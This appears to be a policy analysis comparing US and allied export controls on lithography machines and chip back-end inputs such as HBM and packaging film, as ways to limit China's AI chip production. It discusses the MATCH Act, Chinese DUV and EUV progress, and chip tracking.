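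The effect on joint control over chips is mixed. TSMC, Amkor and Intel will keep their headquarters in Taiwan and the United States, so those governments can still order them to refuse a customer. But new plants in Malaysia or Vietnam give those countries' governments some influence, and any register of AI chips would need inspectors at more sites. Taiwan could also lose bargaining power, because the United States would need its cooperation less. The United States could limit that loss by agreeing in advance to consult Taiwan on packaging controls and to share output from the American plants in an emergency.

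## Choosing between back-end and lithography controls

A government that wants to limit a rival's AI chips can restrict what goes into the finished package, such as memory and film, or the machines that print circuits on the wafer. ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Its only established competitors in lithography are Canon and Nikon of Japan, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

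### What the controls cover now

In 2019 the United States pushed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China, and none has entered the country since. The best machines that Chinese factories can buy use immersion DUV lithography, which passes light through a layer of water to focus it more sharply. These machines can print the features of a 28-nanometre chip in one exposure, but a 7-nanometre chip requires multipatterning, in which the factory splits a layer's pattern into several simpler ones and prints them one after another. Multipatterning takes more machine time, and each exposure has to line up with the earlier ones.

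The limits on DUV machines are partial. The Netherlands began requiring export licences for the most advanced immersion machines in September 2023 and for two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, a year later, according to Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026). The Dutch government can still approve sales, and it has no general ban on servicing machines in China.

China bought many DUV machines before the rules tightened. AI Futures Project reports that the country imported about 180 between 2021 and 2024, and according to Huxiu it now has about 343 ASML immersion machines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to ASML machines it had stockpiled.

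### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would turn these partial limits into something close to a ban. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (Office of Rep. Baumgartner) describes two main provisions. One prohibits sales of the most important tools, including immersion DUV machines, to anyone in China. The other restricts exports and technical support to every factory run by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The Office of Sen. Ricketts (2026) says the bill is meant to stop Chinese companies from buying through front companies and allies from selling tools and services that American companies are barred from selling.

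Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar controls. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies through the foreign direct product rule. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that a waiver could allow more time for negotiations. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML's machines contain American technology, so the United States could threaten to cut the company off from that technology, fine it or seize its assets.

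Lawmakers have already weakened the bill. They dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which carve deep holes at very low temperatures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. ASML would now need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from servicing them, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

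The MATCH Act is not yet law. On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Five days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought it might be delayed until next year. According to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026), the Dutch government calls the act's reach "unacceptable between partners" and has sent its trade minister to Washington to argue against it.

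The bill would also affect the back end. Huxiu lists tools that etch and fill through-silicon vias, the vertical connections in an HBM stack, among the equipment the bill would prohibit. If that item stays in the bill, it would close the gap that lets Tokyo Electron sell China etching machines for HBM. Huxiu also says the bill's definition of a restricted facility could cover Chinese toolmakers such as Naura, which is developing a hybrid bonder.

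### Chinese machines and SMIC's processes

In July 2026 The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started mass-producing immersion DUV machines, and that SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were due to receive the first ones that year. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents this as refuting AI Futures Project's June forecast that China would reach commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s.

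The two are easier to reconcile than that suggests. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML makes about 130 a year. The Chinese machines also depend on foreign parts, notably Japanese ones, according to *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* (Killian, 2026). Still, deliveries to three large chipmakers are better evidence than a prototype, and the forecast now looks too slow.

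EUV is much further away. China has a prototype that has not made any chips, and James considers 2030 a more realistic date for working chips than the official target of 2028. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype EUV light source and said volume production was three to five years away, according to Internetua (2026), which relays the South China Morning Post. Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs admit fragmentation is undermining the country's ASML alternative* notes that ASML needed nearly two decades after its own prototype to solve yield problems.

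Without EUV, SMIC has to keep using DUV to make denser chips. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its next chips, according to Epoch AI. SMIC's next process, N+4, should reach about 137 million. TSMC plans two more generations by 2029, so Epoch AI expects TSMC's density lead to stay at roughly two to one through 2030.

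### How the controls compare

The table compares two lithography controls with two back-end ones. The film and glass cloth column describes a control that no government is known to have imposed.

| Question | EUV machines | Immersion DUV machines and service | HBM | Film and glass cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does AI chip output fall? | It is already lower | After several years | After one to two years, once stocks run low | After about nine months, if little leaks |
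| How long does the effect last? | Until at least 2030 | Until Chinese machines arrive in volume | Probably until the late 2020s | Three to six years |
| Can the target stockpile? | It never received a machine | It has about 343 machines | It bought about 13 million stacks | Yes, though film may expire |
| Can governments trace it? | Easily | Easily | With difficulty | Barely, once it is in a substrate |
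| Who has to agree? | The Netherlands and the US | The Netherlands, Japan and the US | South Korea and the US | Japan, plus Taiwan and South Korea for substrates |
| What do suppliers lose? | Sales they never made | Perhaps 15% of ASML's revenue | Little during a shortage | Little |
| How might China retaliate? | It has lived with the ban since 2019 | Against Dutch and Japanese companies | It banned mineral exports a day after the US rule | Probably against Japan |

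ASML's losses from a DUV ban would be unusually large. Bank of America estimates that a full ban on immersion sales and service would cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent, according to Huxiu. China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales, so the company would lose nearly three-quarters of its business there. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. By comparison, a film ban would cost Ajinomoto perhaps $130 million.

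China would probably retaliate strongly against a DUV ban, for the same reason that suppliers would lose so much. Immersion machines make chips for cars, phones and appliances as well as for AI, so a ban would threaten much of China's chip industry. Beijing has already denounced the three American bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Nexperia dispute showed how quickly China can act against companies in the Netherlands.

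### Machines last, materials run out

A factory uses an HBM stack once but can use a lithography machine for decades. A stock of memory or film therefore runs out, while a stock of machines shrinks only as they break down. Suppose that China loses all foreign service and spare parts, that a tenth of its immersion machines fail each year, and that it builds 20 new ones a year. Then

Mₜ₊₁ = 0.9 × Mₜ + 20

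where Mₜ is the number of working machines in year t. Starting from 343, China would still have about 284 after five years. If it built none, it would have about 203. Both failure rates and Chinese output are guesses, but even the worse case leaves a large industry.

Making AI chips requires very few of those machines. Suppose one exposes 200 wafers an hour for 600 hours a month, and a 7-nanometre wafer needs 40 immersion exposures. The machine can then support 200 × 600 / 40 = 3,000 wafers a month. A wafer holds about 143 dies of the size in Huawei's Ascend 950, and at a yield of 35 percent, about 50 work. Making 1.5 million working chips a year, each with two dies, takes 3.75 million good dies if 80 percent of packages succeed. Those dies require 75,000 wafers, which about two machines can expose in a year.

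Even if these assumptions are too generous by a factor of five, Huawei would still need only about ten machines. SMIC could keep them running with parts from the other machines, though only some of the 343 are precise enough for the finest layers. A ban on new DUV machines would therefore barely reduce next year's supply of AI logic dies. A ban on servicing the machines would hurt makers of ordinary chips first.

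One advantage of controlling large machines rather than materials is that they are easier for regulators to track. ASML sells its lithography machines in small numbers and its engineers install and maintain them, so it knows where they are. Nobody could keep a similar list of 13 million HBM stacks or every roll of film. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that if the company had to stop servicing its machines, other technicians would take over and the West would permanently lose its influence. He has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but ASML would lose information about the machines if it stopped servicing them.

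### Which gives more leverage

People who favour back-end controls argue that memory currently limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. Each HBM stack it fails to get therefore reduces its output by part of a finished chip, while losing a lithography machine removes capacity that AI chips barely use. Evidence from 2026 supports the premise that memory is the bottleneck, since Huawei put slower memory in about half of its chips while Chinese factories could have made more logic dies. HBM also goes almost entirely into AI chips, so restricting it does less damage to other industries than restricting lithography.

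The argument also depends on China being unable to replace the input before its stocks run out, and the evidence for this is weaker. The HBM stockpile lasted about two years, and by then CXMT was starting limited production of HBM3E. Success with HBM is also weak evidence that other back-end controls would work. Refusing to package Huawei's chips would achieve almost nothing, because Chinese companies already package them.

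The opposing argument is that back-end inputs are easier to copy, so controlling them gives less lasting leverage than controlling lithography. China has gone without EUV for seven years and has not made a chip with an EUV machine of its own. In the same period, its packagers learned to assemble hundreds of thousands of AI chips a year. The disadvantage of lacking EUV also grows over time, because TSMC keeps moving to denser processes. Nvidia's 2028 chips should stack two layers of 1.6-nanometre logic, which would give them more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of surface, nearly four times as many as SMIC's N+4.

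But only some back-end inputs are easy to copy. China may need three to six years to replace build-up film or processor testers, not much less than the expected wait for a Chinese EUV machine. Forecasts about lithography can also be wrong, as the arrival of Chinese DUV machines shows.

The case for back-end controls, mainly on HBM, is therefore stronger for the next year or two, while the case for lithography controls, mainly keeping the ban on EUV, is stronger for the 2030s. Neither case gives much support to a sudden ban on DUV machines as a way to reduce AI chip output quickly.

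### How memory, packaging and lithography depend on each other

Back-end and lithography controls each change how well the other works. CXMT prints the memory dies in its HBM with immersion DUV machines. According to Epoch AI, HBM takes about 9 percent of CXMT's DRAM wafers in 2026. At 30,000 HBM wafers a month, that implies a total of about 330,000 DRAM wafers a month. Analysts expect the company to triple its capacity by 2030, which would add about 670,000 wafers a month. If we further assume that each memory wafer needs ten immersion exposures, CXMT would need about 56 more machines.

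That is almost three years of Chinese production at 20 machines a year, and SMIC and Hua Hong want those machines too. A DUV ban could therefore slow China's memory growth in the late 2020s, even though it would hardly affect logic dies in 2027. It would also make the HBM control last longer. Much of the apparent back-end leverage over HBM depends on how well China can make the memory dies.

Packaging can partly make up for weaker lithography. An Ascend 950 has about 800 square millimetres of logic, which would hold 90 billion transistors at the maximum density of SMIC's N+3 process. TSMC could fit the same number into about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI describes Huawei's plans for the next two years as largely a packaging roadmap, because the company has to close the gap mainly by putting more silicon in each package. If China obtained EUV machines, it would need fewer dies per package,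 and controls on substrate materials would have less effect.

Huawei is also trying to compensate outside the package by connecting up to 8,192 chips in one system. Epoch AI thinks this could help with some workloads, but such a system needs more power, more networking and better software. It also cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection at once.

### When the limit moves from memory to logic

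A simple formula shows why the best control can change:

C = P × min(L, H)

C is the computing power that a country's chipmakers produce in a year, P is the performance of each chip, L is the number of chips they have logic dies for, and H is the number they have memory for. The number of chips they can make is the smaller of L and H.

Suppose there are enough logic dies for 5 million chips but only enough memory for 1.5 million, and each chip has half the computing power of an H100. Memory limits output to 1.5 million chips, or 750,000 H100-equivalents. Doubling the memory supply would double output, while doubling the supply of logic dies would not change it. Once there was enough memory for all 5 million chips, output would reach 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and only more logic dies or better chips could raise it further.

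Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei with only Chinese HBM show the change in progress. Nvidia's lead is the product of its advantages in memory supply (73 times in 2026 and 11 in 2028) and in computing power per gigabyte (2.7 and 9), so logarithms can divide the gap between them. Memory supply accounts for

ln 73 / ln(73 × 2.7) = 81 percent

of the gap in 2026, and for ln 11 / ln(11 × 9), or 52 percent, in 2028. The rest reflects how much computing each company can pair with its memory, which depends heavily on transistor density and packaging.

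Epoch AI also tests an optimistic case in which China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up from 880,000 in 2026 but only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Even if the HBM control failed completely, Huawei would stay well behind because its chips are weaker.

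### Less Chinese output within a year

A government that wants China to make fewer AI chips in 2027 should start by enforcing the HBM control it already has. Huawei will probably use up its old stock of foreign HBM this year, so the main task is to stop smugglers from replacing it.

The gain from new enforcement alone could be small. Epoch AI estimates that the foreign HBM Huawei obtained in 2026 supports only 40,000 H100-equivalents. If smuggling continued at that rate in 2027, ending it would remove computing power equal to less than 5 percent of Huawei's 2026 output. Reducing output further would require targeting CXMT, which makes Chinese HBM and probably also the slower memory in the Ascend 950PR. Denying CXMT service and spare parts for its foreign machines could limit its production, though its stock of parts would delay the effect.

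The MATCH Act would take time to help. If it became law on December 31, 2026, the 150 days it gives allies would end on May 30, 2027, and new rules would then have to affect production before the end of 2027. Restrictions on film might take effect sooner, but only if Japan accepted the retaliation and persuaded Taiwan and South Korea to restrict substrates.

A government concerned mainly with how much computing power China has, wherever the chips were made, should also consider controls on finished chips. Faisal reports that another of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class processors to China for at least 18 months.

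### A gap that lasts a decade

The ban on EUV matters most for maintaining a gap until the mid-2030s. It is already in place, requires few governments to cooperate and costs ASML no existing sales. If China took half as long as ASML to get from a prototype to high-volume production, it would have EUV in the mid-2030s. This estimate is rough because China can study working machines, while ASML had to discover whether EUV could work at all.

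The next priority should be the components used in Chinese lithography machines. If those machines need Japanese components, restricting the components would slow the supply of new machines to both SMIC and CXMT. Japan would have to agree, and it would bear most of the risk of retaliation. The components are also smaller than the machines and easier to resell.

Whether to ban new immersion DUV machines is a closer decision. A ban would slow the growth of Chinese memory. But *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says it would also speed up China's development of rival machines. ASML stands to lose billions from the bill, so his view is not neutral. China also developed its first immersion machines while ASML was still selling there, which suggests that continued sales would not stop that work. A ban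 seems worthwhile for a government with a ten-year horizon if Japan and the Netherlands join willingly. If they comply only under threat, that government risks losing their help with EUV, which matters more.

### Knowing where chips go

Lithography controls offer little to a government that mainly wants to know who has AI chips. A lithography machine's records can show how many wafers it exposed, but not who bought the finished processors. Packagers are a better place to start because they can record each chip as it leaves the plant. The Chip Security Act would add later checks by directing the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Nvidia says it will require companies that rent out its chips outside the United States to install software that can track the chips.

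This aim conflicts with using the same companies to cut off supplies. A chip designer that loses access to Taiwanese packagers may move to Chinese ones, which report nothing to the United States. For chips that China makes and packages at home, ASML's service visits could at least help a government estimate how many advanced wafers Chinese factories can produce. Requiring a licence for each service contract, with reports on the machine's location and condition, would preserve more of that information than a ban on servicing.
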